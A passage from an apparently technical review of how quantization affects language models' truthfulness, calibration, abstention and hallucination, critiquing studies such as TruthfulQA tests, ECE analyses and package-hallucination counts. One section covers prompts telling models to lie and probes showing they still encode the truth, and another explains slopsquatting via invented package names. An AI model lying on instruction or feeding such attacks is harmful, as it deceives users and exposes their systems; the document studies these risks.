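| AQLM with PV-tuning, 2x8, 2-bit | 30.63 | 49.53 | 24.38 | 56.21 | 29.11 | 16.36 |

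The multiple-choice scores fall a little at 4 bits and much further at 2 bits. The MC1 percentages fit a test of 790 questions better than the full 817. Assuming 790 questions, the original model answered 305 correctly, the AWQ copy 288, the GPTQ copy 287, and the 2-bit copies 252 and 242. If a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, chance alone could produce a net difference of 17 or 18 questions, so each 4-bit loss is borderline on its own. The other model, Llama 2 13B Chat, also lost 0.5 points under AWQ and 2.7 under GPTQ. All four 4-bit copies scored lower than their originals, which suggests a small real effect. The 2-bit losses are too large to be chance.

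A quantized copy's MC1 score can fall because of general damage, even if the copy doesn't repeat more misconceptions. Guessing among four or five options gives 20 to 25%, so a damaged model that can no longer tell the options apart will fall from 39% towards that level. Fu and colleagues did not count which false answers the copies chose or run the edited trivia questions from the TruthfulQA paper, either of which would help to separate revived misconceptions from general damage. General damage is a plausible explanation for the 2x8 copy, which also lost almost 29 points on plain affirmative statements.

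#### Why one 2-bit copy beats the original

The 1x16 copy scores 26.39 on Truth × Info, against 16.51 for the original, although Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models do worse on TruthfulQA. The whole gain comes from Info, which rises from 27.46 to 44.17, while Truth is almost unchanged. Both 2-bit copies also beat both 4-bit copies on Truth × Info, but they score lower than the 4-bit copies on the multiple-choice measures.

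The prompt may explain this, because it includes a warning about common myths and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model is completely certain. One of the six worked examples gives that reply to a question about the square root of a banana. A copy that followed the instruction less strictly would answer more questions and be more informative, without being any better at telling truth from myth. Lin and colleagues' own prompts also changed how truthful GPT-3 was, but not how many of its replies were both true and informative.

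PV-tuning may also have contributed, since its extra training changes the model in ways that rounding does not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2x8 copy had PV-tuning too and its Info score barely rose.

The two averages also leave a wide range for the share of replies that were both true and informative, from 0 to 27% for the original and from 4 to 44% for the 1x16 copy. About 40% of the original's replies were graded false and only 27% informative, so at least 12% must have been graded both false and uninformative. A refusal to comment should count as true, so GPT-4o may have graded some evasive replies incorrectly.

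The paper also tests DoLa, a decoding method that raises most of these scores for the originals and the copies alike.

### Prompts that ask for lies

According to the abstract of *Quantized but Deceptive?*, quantized models are "very susceptible" to producing false outputs under misleading prompts. Fu and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction before the true-or-false question. The instruction describes an honest assistant, an assistant that judges correctness, or a dishonest assistant "that always lies". GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each version, for a total of 18 prompts. One of the deceptive rewordings tells the model that its role is to deceive users with false answers.

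Accuracy stayed high and stable under the honest and neutral prompts, but varied widely and often fell sharply under the deceptive ones. Fu and colleagues report that this happened whether the models were at 16, 4 or 2 bits, which undercuts the claim that quantization makes a model easier to mislead. That claim would require accuracy to fall more between the honest and deceptive prompts for the quantized copy than for the original. If the original fell from 97% to 47% and the copy from 95% to 45%, for example, the copy would be no more open to deception. Fu and colleagues show the results as charts and don't estimate this difference. They still attribute the susceptibility to quantization in their conclusion, although their list of limitations leaves the effect of quantization on deceptive prompting for later research.

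Accuracy is also an awkward measure here, because a model told to lie follows the instruction by answering "False" to a true statement, and would score 0% if it always obeyed. A copy whose accuracy fell less than the original's might be more resistant to lying, or it might just follow instructions less well. These prompts also differ from the way misconceptions usually reach a model. A user is more likely to write that some people believe a false claim and ask what the model thinks. Fu and colleagues mention testing such prompts as further work.

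### What the layer probes measure

When a model is told to lie and gives a false answer, its activations may still distinguish true statements from false ones. To examine this, Fu and colleagues recorded each layer's activations at the last token before the answer in the original Llama 3.1 8B, its 4-bit AWQ copy and several other models. They compared three deceptive prompts with one honest prompt.

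Their first measure is the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each class, averaged over all the numbers in a layer's activations. For example, if one of these numbers is 1.9 and 2.1 for two true statements and 0.9 and 1.1 for two false ones, the class averages are 2 and 1. The variance between the classes is 0.25 and the variance within each is 0.01, so the ratio is 25. If the values were 1 and 3 for the true statements and 0 and 2 for the false ones, the averages would be the same but the ratio would be 0.25. The ratio was generally higher under the honest prompt and highest in the original models. It was largest for affirmative statements and smallest for disjunctions.

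They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a statement is true. They tested it on each of the six topics in turn after training it on the other five, so that it could not succeed by learning about cities or chemical symbols. Probe accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers and levelled off near 100% in the later ones. This pattern was nearly identical for all four prompts and for the original model and the AWQ copy.

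Deceptive prompts lowered the ratio but not the probe's accuracy. These results are compatible because the ratio treats each number separately, while a probe can combine thousands of them. Two classes that overlap on every number can still be separable when the numbers are combined.

Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models still "know" the truth when they give false answers, where "know" means only that a linear classifier, or probe, can separate true from false statements. The evidence supports this for 4-bit copies on simple facts, but it is less clear that the model uses the information the probe finds. If they trained a separate probe for each prompt, the probe might also have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. A model that consistently lied would be about to answer "False" to every true statement, so the probe could identify true statements by reversing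 the model's answer. Training the probe under the honest prompt and testing it under a deceptive one would rule this out.

The probes also used simple facts that the 4-bit copies answer almost perfectly, rather than popular misconceptions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing misconceptions. It trained probes on three chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all in NF4, using pairs of one true and one false answer to the same question. Its four datasets include TruthfulQA, which it describes as the hardest because the wrong answers mimic plausible human errors. The results suggest that the distinction between true and false answers survives 4-bit rounding, but they can't show how much of it rounding removed, because every model was in NF4.

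### Later tests of TruthfulQA

Three studies from 2026 again measure truthfulness in quantized models, but on models released in 2024. Kurt's is the closest to a replication. It tested the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 13 GGUF formats, with the model's chat template and no worked examples. Its generation score is the share of replies worded more like a true reference answer than a false one.

| Format | MC1 | MC2 | Generation |
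|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 39.53 | 54.79 | 46.27 |
| Q8_0 | 39.41 | 54.81 | 46.02 |
| Q5_K_M | 38.56 | 54.45 | 43.82 |
| Q4_K_M | 37.45 | 54.49 | 47.12 |
| Q4_0 | 38.31 | 52.68 | 52.88 |
| Q3_K_M | 39.53 | 54.56 | 43.57 |
| Q3_K_S | 36.96 | 54.08 | 47.37 |

The 4-bit formats lost 1.0 to 2.1 points on MC1, about as much as Fu and colleagues' copies or slightly less. Two of the 13 formats equalled the original and the rest scored below it. Scores did not fall steadily as bit width decreased, since one 3-bit format equalled the original and another had the lowest score. Each MC1 score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This overstates the uncertainty when formats are compared on the same questions, but the differences are still too small to rank the formats.

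The generation score is less informative because it counts shared words. A reply that denies a link between knuckle cracking and arthritis can closely match the false answer that asserts one. Q4_0 has the best generation score of all the formats but the worst MC2 score.

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, tested 4-bit copies of six models with 7 to about 70 billion parameters. They measured how much of the original's score each copy kept on MC1 and on a generation score that grades answers by similarity to the reference answers. Quantized models kept about as much of their generation score as of their MC1 score, while pruned models kept more of their generation score. Ning and colleagues warn against reading the pruned models' result as an improvement in truthfulness, because those models had become worse at choosing the true answer. The same caution applies to the 2-bit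 copy with the high Truth × Info score.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reported larger losses on a broader measure of truthfulness, which combined tests of misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B kept 91 to 93% of the original's truthfulness scores, and those of Qwen2.5 7B kept 93 to 95%. The same copies kept at least 97% of the original's accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The 8-bit copies of Llama did no better than the 4-bit ones, but the 8-bit method rounded activations as well as weights.

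von Rad and colleagues also found that truthfulness tended to fall together with general performance across 17 compressed models. Only six of those were quantized and the rest were pruned or distilled (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), so the correlation says little about differences between quantized copies.

At 2 bits, a model can also get a reasonable multiple-choice score even though it writes incoherent text. This happened with two of the several 2-bit copies of an 11-billion-parameter Polish model made in *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026). In one of them, the software had left out a step needed to undo a transformation of the weights. The resulting errors affected all the options about equally, which preserved their order, but in generated text they accumulated and ruined the output within five to ten tokens. Fu and colleagues' 1x16 copy shows the opposite pattern, with lower multiple-choice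 scores and a Truth score that barely moved, so neither form of TruthfulQA can replace the other at 2 bits.

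## Confidence and calibration

A false answer does less harm if the model gives it a low probability, because software can then flag or withhold it. Catching false answers this way depends on both calibration and discrimination, and quantization can change either one while accuracy stays the same.

### Two formulas for calibration error

Calculating the expected calibration error starts with sorting n answers into M bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin B_m, acc(B_m) is the share of correct answers, conf(B_m) is the average confidence, and |B_m| is the number of answers.

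ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 40 right, and answers another 50 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 25 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in each bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. If quantization raises the first confidence to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the first gap grows to 0.15 and ECE rises to 0.125, while accuracy stays at 65%.

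Discrimination has not changed either. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.66 before and after because the first group of answers still has the higher confidence. A copy that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65 and still got 65 right would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5.

ECE usually has bins of equal width. If a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.9, they fall into one bin, and ECE reduces to a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses bins that each hold the same number of questions. It also covers every option and not just the chosen one. With C options,

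ACE = (1 / CM) × Σ_c Σ_m |acc(B_m, c) − conf(B_m, c)|

For each option c, the calculation sorts the questions by the probability the model gave to c and divides them into M equal bins. It then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of questions on which c is the right answer.

Suppose the model gives option A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on four two-option questions, and A is correct on the first and third. With two bins, the average probabilities are 0.85 and 0.25, and A is correct on half the questions in each bin, so the gaps are 0.35 and 0.25. Option B has the same two gaps, so ACE is 0.30. With ten bins, the ECE of the same four answers is 0.35, so ACE and ECE results are not directly comparable.

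### The first finding, on 4-bit GPTQ copies

The first detailed evidence came from Proskurina and colleagues, who made 4-bit GPTQ copies of 13 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The models belong to four families: BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA. The six benchmarks test science facts, reading comprehension and common sense. One of them, HellaSwag, asks the model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text from four. These are the results on HellaSwag for the models with about 7 billion parameters:

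| Model | Confidence in the true answer, 16-bit | 4-bit | Confidence in the chosen answer, 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 56.83% | 53.69% | 96.80% | 96.48% |
| Mistral | 61.14% | 59.73% | 96.85% | 96.89% |
| BLOOM | 46.24% | 45.23% | 96.26% | 96.30% |
| OPT | 50.37% | 49.78% | 96.51% | 96.50% |

Confidence in the true answer fell significantly in all four, while confidence in the chosen answer hardly moved. A model that gives about 97% to whichever option it picks can give the true answer a high probability only by picking it, so its average confidence in the true answer nearly equals its accuracy. The original LLaMA chose the right continuation on 56.94% of the questions, and its average confidence in the true answer was 56.83%. LLaMA's 3-point loss on HellaSwag therefore probably means that the quantized copy chose wrong continuations more often, not that it became less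 confident in its choices. The copy did become less confident in its choices on other tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its confidence in its chosen answers fell from 75.75% to 68.95%.

Calibration error rose most for LLaMA on HellaSwag, by 4.07 points from 37.8, or about a tenth. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that quantization generally amplifies calibration error that was already high. In their table, however, the error on BoolQ fell by 2.85 points for the smallest BLOOM model and by 3.48 for the smallest OPT model.

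The absolute ECE values in that table are hard to reconcile with the formula, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the original Mistral had an average confidence of 95.23% and an accuracy of 78.89%, so its ECE should be at least 16 points, but the table gives 4.78. The ECE and confidence values probably come from different calculations. The change in ECE between a model and its quantized copy is still informative if both were measured the same way.

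Quantization had the largest effect on the probabilities of answers in which the original model had the least confidence, as expected from their small margins. The probabilities of the true answers also changed less in larger models, but LLaMA's changed more than those of other models its size. LLaMA had the largest changes in most of these comparisons, so the average over families is a poor guide to how a particular model will change.

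### Later tests with 8-bit and NF4 copies

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a milder conclusion. They compared five models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with versions quantized using LLM.int8() and NF4. The models answered each question with a single token, on five datasets that included BoolQ, HellaSwag and one for toxic comment detection.

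Average confidence was slightly lower in most 4-bit copies, but a few drops were large, such as 13 points for Llama 2 on toxic comments and 10 points for Mistral on HellaSwag. ACE did not change in a consistent direction. It stayed the same or rose in both Qwen models and tended to fall in the Mistral copies. Llama 2 was consistently better calibrated at 8 bits but had mixed results at 4. Singh and Sajjad call the overall effect minor.

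Calibration can change little even when quantization makes a model much less accurate. On toxic comments, the 4-bit copy of Llama 2 lost 14 points of accuracy and 13 points of confidence, so the average gap between the two stayed about the same.

The two studies used different quantization methods, models and ways of scoring answers, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to GPTQ. Neither measured whether the models were still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

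### Shifts towards one answer in small models

Abbas and colleagues re-examined calibration in their eight small models, comparing two quantized formats with the 16-bit originals on five multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 80 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the change in expected calibration error excluded zero. About four would do so by chance, since the intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Calibration improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five.

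The largest loss, an increase of 0.154, was for the NF4 copy of SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ. At every bit width, this model's probability of "yes" barely distinguished questions whose answer is "yes" from the others, with an AUROC of 0.52 at 16 bits and 0.55 at 4 bits. The change was in how often it said "yes", which fell from 58% to 19%, although "yes" is the right answer to 62% of the questions.

A simplified example shows how such a shift can raise ECE. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question, and "yes" is right 62% of the time. It always answers "yes", so ECE is 0.07. If rounding lowers the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 0.6, the probability becomes 0.40. The model now always answers "no" with a confidence of 0.60 and is right 38% of the time, so ECE is 0.22. The model's answers don't depend on the question either before or after rounding, and adding 0.6 back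 to the logit would undo the whole change.

Abbas and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the real models. They used half of the questions to estimate one constant to add to the logit, then applied it to the other half. Adding a constant does not change the ranking of the questions within each half. With this correction, the 0.154 increase became a decrease of 0.031.

| Model and format, on BoolQ | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | After removing the shift |
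|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, NF4 | −10.7 points | +0.154 | −0.031 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | −6.1 points | +0.037 | −0.008 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, LLM.int8() | +2.6 points | −0.020 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-3-1B, NF4 | −5.7 points | −0.020 | −0.011 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, NF4 | +2.3 points | −0.022 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NF4 | −1.5 points | −0.071 | −0.055 |

The correction removed both large losses, but also most of two of the improvements. It works the same way for a model with some knowledge, such as Llama-3.2-1B (AUROC 0.77). Anyone who runs the uncorrected copy still gets badly calibrated probabilities. However, one constant can repair this loss, and it is not evidence that rounding has damaged the model's ability to discriminate.

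A confidence interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small to detect a change. Abbas and colleagues therefore also tested whether each change was small. At the usual level of statistical confidence, they could confirm that 48 of the 80 changes were within 0.02 of zero and 68 were within 0.03. The other 12 include the real losses and some comparisons too noisy to be conclusive.

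These results do not overturn the finding on LLaMA-7B, because Abbas and colleagues tested no GPTQ copies and no models of that size. They also applied their correction only to tests with two options per question. HellaSwag has four options, which differ from one question to the next, so a drift towards "no" cannot explain an increase there. The results on small models do make it doubtful that quantization generally harms calibration, and they show that a large change in ECE can have a simple cause.

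### Falling accuracy with unchanged confidence

At low bit widths, calibration and discrimination can get worse together. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) rounded the weights of two Qwen3 models with the simplest method, using a separate scale for every 64 weights. It used lettered scoring on 1,200 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, with each question in eight option orders. The AUROC in the table is for separating right answers from wrong ones.

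| Model | Bits | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| | 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| | 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| | 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| | 8 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| | 6 | 0.926 | 0.683 | 0.242 | 0.782 |
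| | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| | 3 | 0.617 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

In every row, ECE is almost exactly confidence minus accuracy, which means the models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. Little changes down to 6 bits. At 4 bits, the smaller model's confidence stays at 0.68 while its accuracy falls by 14 points, which accounts for the whole increase in ECE. Its AUROC drops to 0.56, so its confidence is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

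Part of this damage comes from position preference, which at 4 bits made the smaller model choose mostly by letter. To cancel the preference, Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probability over four orders that placed it once in each position. With this averaging, going from 16 to 4 bits raised the smaller model's ECE only from 0.032 to 0.087 and lowered its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.66. The larger model's ECE hardly changed (0.084 and 0.086), and its AUROC fell by 0.014.

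The averaged results also include a real case of good calibration with almost no discrimination. At 3 bits, the larger model's accuracy was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUROC was 0.54. Its ECE was 0.060, lower than the 0.084 of the original model, which had 71% accuracy. Averaging had lowered the 3-bit model's confidence to 0.34, close to the accuracy expected from guessing.

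Better quantizers do less damage at 3 and 4 bits than this simple rounding, so the results in the table do not predict those for GPTQ or NF4 copies of the same models.

### Discrimination by subject area

Discrimination can also vary between subjects. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) compared the Q5_K_M and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions, with 581 to 956 in each of four areas. The model wrote its own answers, and its confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Cacioli made the comparison while investigating why training had failed to make the model better at judging its answers in its weakest area. The reason was that he had diagnosed the weakness in one format and tested the training in the other.

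The comparison uses AUROC and the M-ratio, a measure from signal detection theory. That theory measures task performance as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the two kinds of case an observer has to tell apart. Meta-d′ measures the quality of the confidence on the same scale. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence in right and wrong answers. Confidence separates right from wrong answers more easily when the task is easy, and the M-ratio, meta-d′ / d′, is meant to remove that advantage. A value of 1 means that the confidence is as informative as the performance allows.

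| Area | AUROC, Q5_K_M | AUROC, 16-bit | d′, Q5_K_M | d′, 16-bit | Meta-d′, Q5_K_M | Meta-d′, 16-bit | M-ratio, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.891 | 0.559 | 0.540 | 0.862 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.722 | 0.415 | 0.339 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 0.410 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.518 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
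| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.663 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

AUROC ranks the subject areas in the same order in both formats, but M-ratio ranks arts last at Q5_K_M and first at 16 bits. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio orders, although the ranks in his table give −0.2. With either value, the M-ratio order in one format does not predict the order in the other.

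Most of the reshuffling comes from dividing meta-d′ by d′. The areas' rankings by meta-d′ alone have a correlation of 0.8 between the formats. In arts, however, d′ is much lower at 16 bits than at Q5_K_M and meta-d′ is higher, and both differences raise the 16-bit ratio. With the Q5_K_M value of d′, that ratio would be 0.97 instead of 1.54. The ratio is also more sensitive to changes in d′ when d′ is small. In science at Q5_K_M, raising d′ by 0.1 would lower the ratio from 1.35 to 1.06, and Cacioli warns that the M-ratio is unstable when d′ is below 0.5.

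d′ also probably doesn't measure difficulty well here. At 16 bits, the model answered 69.6% of the science questions correctly, its second-best result, yet science has the lowest d′.

Four areas are too few to show much about an ordering. Two random orders of four items agree completely one time in 24, and have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 one time in four. The AUROCs for arts, history and geography at 16 bits are also within 0.012 of one another, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a different sample of questions could easily have reversed two of them. The software also ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, which normally means drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities. Some answers would then differ even between two runs of the same file.

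AUROC values changed by up to 0.04, with the Q5_K_M copy discriminating better than the original in arts and worse in geography and science. With only one model and one quantized format tested, it is unclear whether that pattern would recur. A safer conclusion is that the subjects where a model is weakest by M-ratio in one format may not be its weakest in the other.

### Confidence stated in words

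People who use a chat program usually see no probabilities, so they have to ask the model how sure it is. They can ask for a number or for a phrase from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points.

There is little evidence on how quantization affects the confidence models state. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) cites a comparison of stated confidence and token probabilities across 80 models, some of them quantized, but does not report how the quantized ones did.

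Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested both kinds of confidence directly, though on questions about images. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model had to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Ferdous showed it the original of each photograph and 18 copies degraded by faults such as blur, glare or poor light.

| Measure | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, NF4 | 7B, NF4 |
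|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies that include a confidence figure | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of the stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of the answer's token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The 4-bit copy of the small model lost only 1.6 points of accuracy, but it left out the confidence figure in more than a third of its replies and often wrote only the name of the dish. The stated figures were barely informative at 16 bits, with an AUROC of 0.56. The 4-bit AUROC of 0.61 covers only the replies that included a figure, so it doesn't show an improvement.

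The 16-bit model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its token probabilities. The model nearly always stated a confidence of about 90%, which is close to its accuracy.

The AUROC of the token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80, perhaps partly because the replies were shorter. When the model begins with the name of the dish, its first token shares probability with the word "Answer", which the prompt asked for. A low probability can then mean that the model was unsure of the format rather than the dish. The test also includes few errors, with the small model giving about ten or eleven wrong answers per version of the 100 photographs.

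Ferdous recommends the 7-billion-parameter model in NF4 over the small model at 16 bits. The two use about the same memory, and the larger one was better on every measure in the table. In the comparisons of factual recall, a larger model at 4 bits also usually beat a smaller one at full precision.

### Declining to answer

A model can decline a question by writing that it does not know, or software can withhold every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Refusals the model writes itself are hard to separate from other changes in its replies. The 2-bit version of Llama that scored unusually well for informativeness on TruthfulQA may have refused less often than the original, but Fu and colleagues did not count refusals.

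Quantization can make a confidence threshold fail without making the model less accurate. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 50% accurate on answers with a confidence of 0.6. Software that withholds answers below 0.8 gives the first 50, of which 40 are right. If quantization lowers their confidence from 0.9 to 0.75 and changes nothing else, the software gives no answers, although the model's accuracy and AUROC are the same. Resetting the threshold to 0.7 restores the original behaviour exactly. A loss of discrimination is more serious, because then no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

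*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests thresholds of this kind on three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using the harder of the two ARC science question sets. It uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the risk of error under a limit, here 10%. With a separate threshold for each bit width, the risk stayed under the limit for every model at every bit width. The share of questions answered was more sensitive to quantization, so a quantized copy can stay under the same limit by answering fewer questions.

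A confidence threshold chosen on one set of inputs may not suit another. Ferdous set a threshold so that each model would answer 90% of the questions about clean photographs, then kept it for degraded ones. Under severe glare, the small 4-bit model answered 65% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions. The larger 4-bit model answered 44% and made no errors. Ferdous gives no such result for the small model at 16 bits, so this comparison shows the benefit of a larger model but not the effect of quantization.

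Quantization might also help with abstention. If rounding mainly changes uncertain answers, disagreement between copies of a model at different bit widths should point to errors. Khan and T tested this idea on 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. They took answers from the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B and ran a copy with fewer bits on the same questions.

Disagreement between the 8-bit and 6-bit copies identified wrong answers hardly better than the entropy of the 8-bit copy's option probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several options. The best measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for entropy, a difference well within the margin of error. Disagreement did no better than entropy on Qwen3-1.7B either. Asking the 8-bit copy of the smaller model the same question again with the options in a different order was more useful, with an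 AUROC of 0.732, but it required reading about a third more data from memory than running the 6-bit copy.

Comparing a model with a badly damaged second copy can be misleading. When the second copy was quantized to 3 bits, one measure of its disagreement with the 8-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.41 for detecting wrong answers, worse than chance. The 3-bit copy gave nearly random answers, so it differed most from the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was most confident, and those answers were the most likely to be right.

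## Hallucination in generated text

A multiple-choice test gives a model a fixed set of answers, but a model that writes a command, a biography or an answer about a long document has to produce the content itself and can go wrong in other ways. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for at least three kinds of failure: inventing something that does not exist, departing from a text that the user supplied, and failing to recognize that a ready-made answer is false. Quantization affects these failures to different degrees, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

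### Invented package names

Hallucinations are easiest to measure when a program can check whether the thing a model names exists. Developers often ask models for the command that installs a package, which is published code that other programs can use. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted how often models invent packages for the Go programming language in *Secure or Suspect?*. They tested five Qwen code models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, at full precision and in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats of bitsandbytes. Their prompts came from 5,435 Stack Overflow questions, 974 short exercises from the MBPP benchmark, and 1,746 entries in a list of existing Go packages.

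The hallucination rate is the number of invented names divided by the number of names the model generated. These are the rates on the Stack Overflow prompts for four of the models:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.6% | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.5B | 46.2% | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| 7B | 34.0% | 34.1% | 10.2% |
| 14B | 30.5% | 29.2% | 37.1% |

Haque and colleagues' 8-bit results don't support their conclusion that quantization consistently increases hallucination. At 8 bits, the 0.5B model's hallucination rate rose slightly on Stack Overflow and fell on MBPP, from 53.58% to 49.21%. The large increases came at 4 bits, where the same model's rate reached 98.78% on MBPP. The 3B model's rate rose by 58.8 points on Stack Overflow at 4 bits, but its starting rate was exactly one third, which may be based on only a few names.

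The 7B model improved on the Stack Overflow prompts but not on the prompts from the package list, where its hallucination rate rose from 50.8% at 8 bits to 60.1% at 4 bits.

The rates also don't reflect a large change in how many names the models produced. The 1.5B model generated 21,439 names on Stack Overflow at full precision and only 7,550 at 4 bits. Multiplying these totals by the rates gives a drop from about 9,900 to 4,750 invented names and from about 11,500 to 2,800 real ones. The hallucination rate rose because the real names fell by a larger proportion. The damage to the 0.5B model is clearer, because it generated nearly as many names as before (8,431 against 8,748) but the real ones fell from about 5,200 to 330.

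Haque and colleagues break down the invented package names from one quantized copy, the 1.5B model at 4 bits. On Stack Overflow, about half were not package names at all, including 1,372 file paths and 961 other strings that were not web addresses. Without the same breakdown for the original model, it is unclear how much of this comes from quantization. They checked each name by requesting its web address, but acknowledge that Go can sometimes install a package whose address doesn't respond, so some names they counted as invented may be real.

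#### Why an invented name is a security risk

Go identifies a package by its address, usually that of a GitHub repository. Anyone can open a GitHub account and create a repository. An attacker can therefore repeatedly ask a model similar questions, note which nonexistent addresses recur, and publish malicious code at one of them. A user who is then given a command with that address and runs it without checking installs the malicious code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

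The attack depends on a model repeating the same fake names. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work on 16 models writing Python and JavaScript, in which almost 20% of the suggested packages did not exist and the models often produced the same fake names again. They did not measure repetition in the quantized copies. Repetition matters more than the hallucination rate, because a copy that keeps inventing the same ten addresses is easier to exploit than one that produces thousands of different strings. The rate can also include invented file paths, which an attacker cannot register.

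They also checked the packages that existed for known security flaws. For the 7B model on Stack Overflow, the share with a known flaw rose from 12.9% to 19.6% at 4 bits, but the number of flawed packages fell from about 356 to 291 because the model named far fewer real packages. For the 0.5B model, both the share and the number fell.

### Invented facts in biographies

Checking a paragraph of prose is harder, because somebody has to split it into claims and look each one up. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) automated both steps. They compared 16-bit Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 32 and 72 billion) with five quantized versions of each model: 8-bit floating point (FP8), GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits and NF4. For one task, the models wrote biographies of 100 people, from very obscure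 to very famous. One language model extracted the checkable claims from each biography, and another compared them with Google search results.

The score, VeriScore, is a harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a biography makes C claims, of which S have support, and K is the median number of claims over all biographies,

precision = S / C, recall = min(S / K, 1), score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

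If K is 20, a biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75, while one with 9 out of 10 scores only 0.60, although it has one unsupported claim instead of five. A quantized copy that writes less can therefore score lower even when it makes fewer unsupported claims.

On average over the five models, the FP8 copies scored 0.8 points above the originals and the 8-bit GPTQ copies 0.1 below. The 4-bit copies lost 1.3 points with AWQ, 1.9 with GPTQ and 2.1 with NF4, and only the NF4 loss was statistically significant.

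Most of this decline came from biographies with no checkable claims, which score zero. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote such a biography for 29% of the people, its FP8 copy for 30%, and its NF4 copy for 52%. Refusing to write about someone is unhelpful, but it is not a hallucination, so the averages don't show that 4-bit models invent more about people. This NF4 copy may well have made fewer false claims in total than the original. Rounding may also make a model more willing to answer, which would explain the high informativeness of Fu and colleagues' 2-bit Llama copy on TruthfulQA.

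Scores dropped most, by up to 3.7 points, for the most famous people. Mekala and colleagues attribute the smaller drops for obscure people to scores that were already low. The same problem complicates comparisons of rare and common facts in tests of recall.

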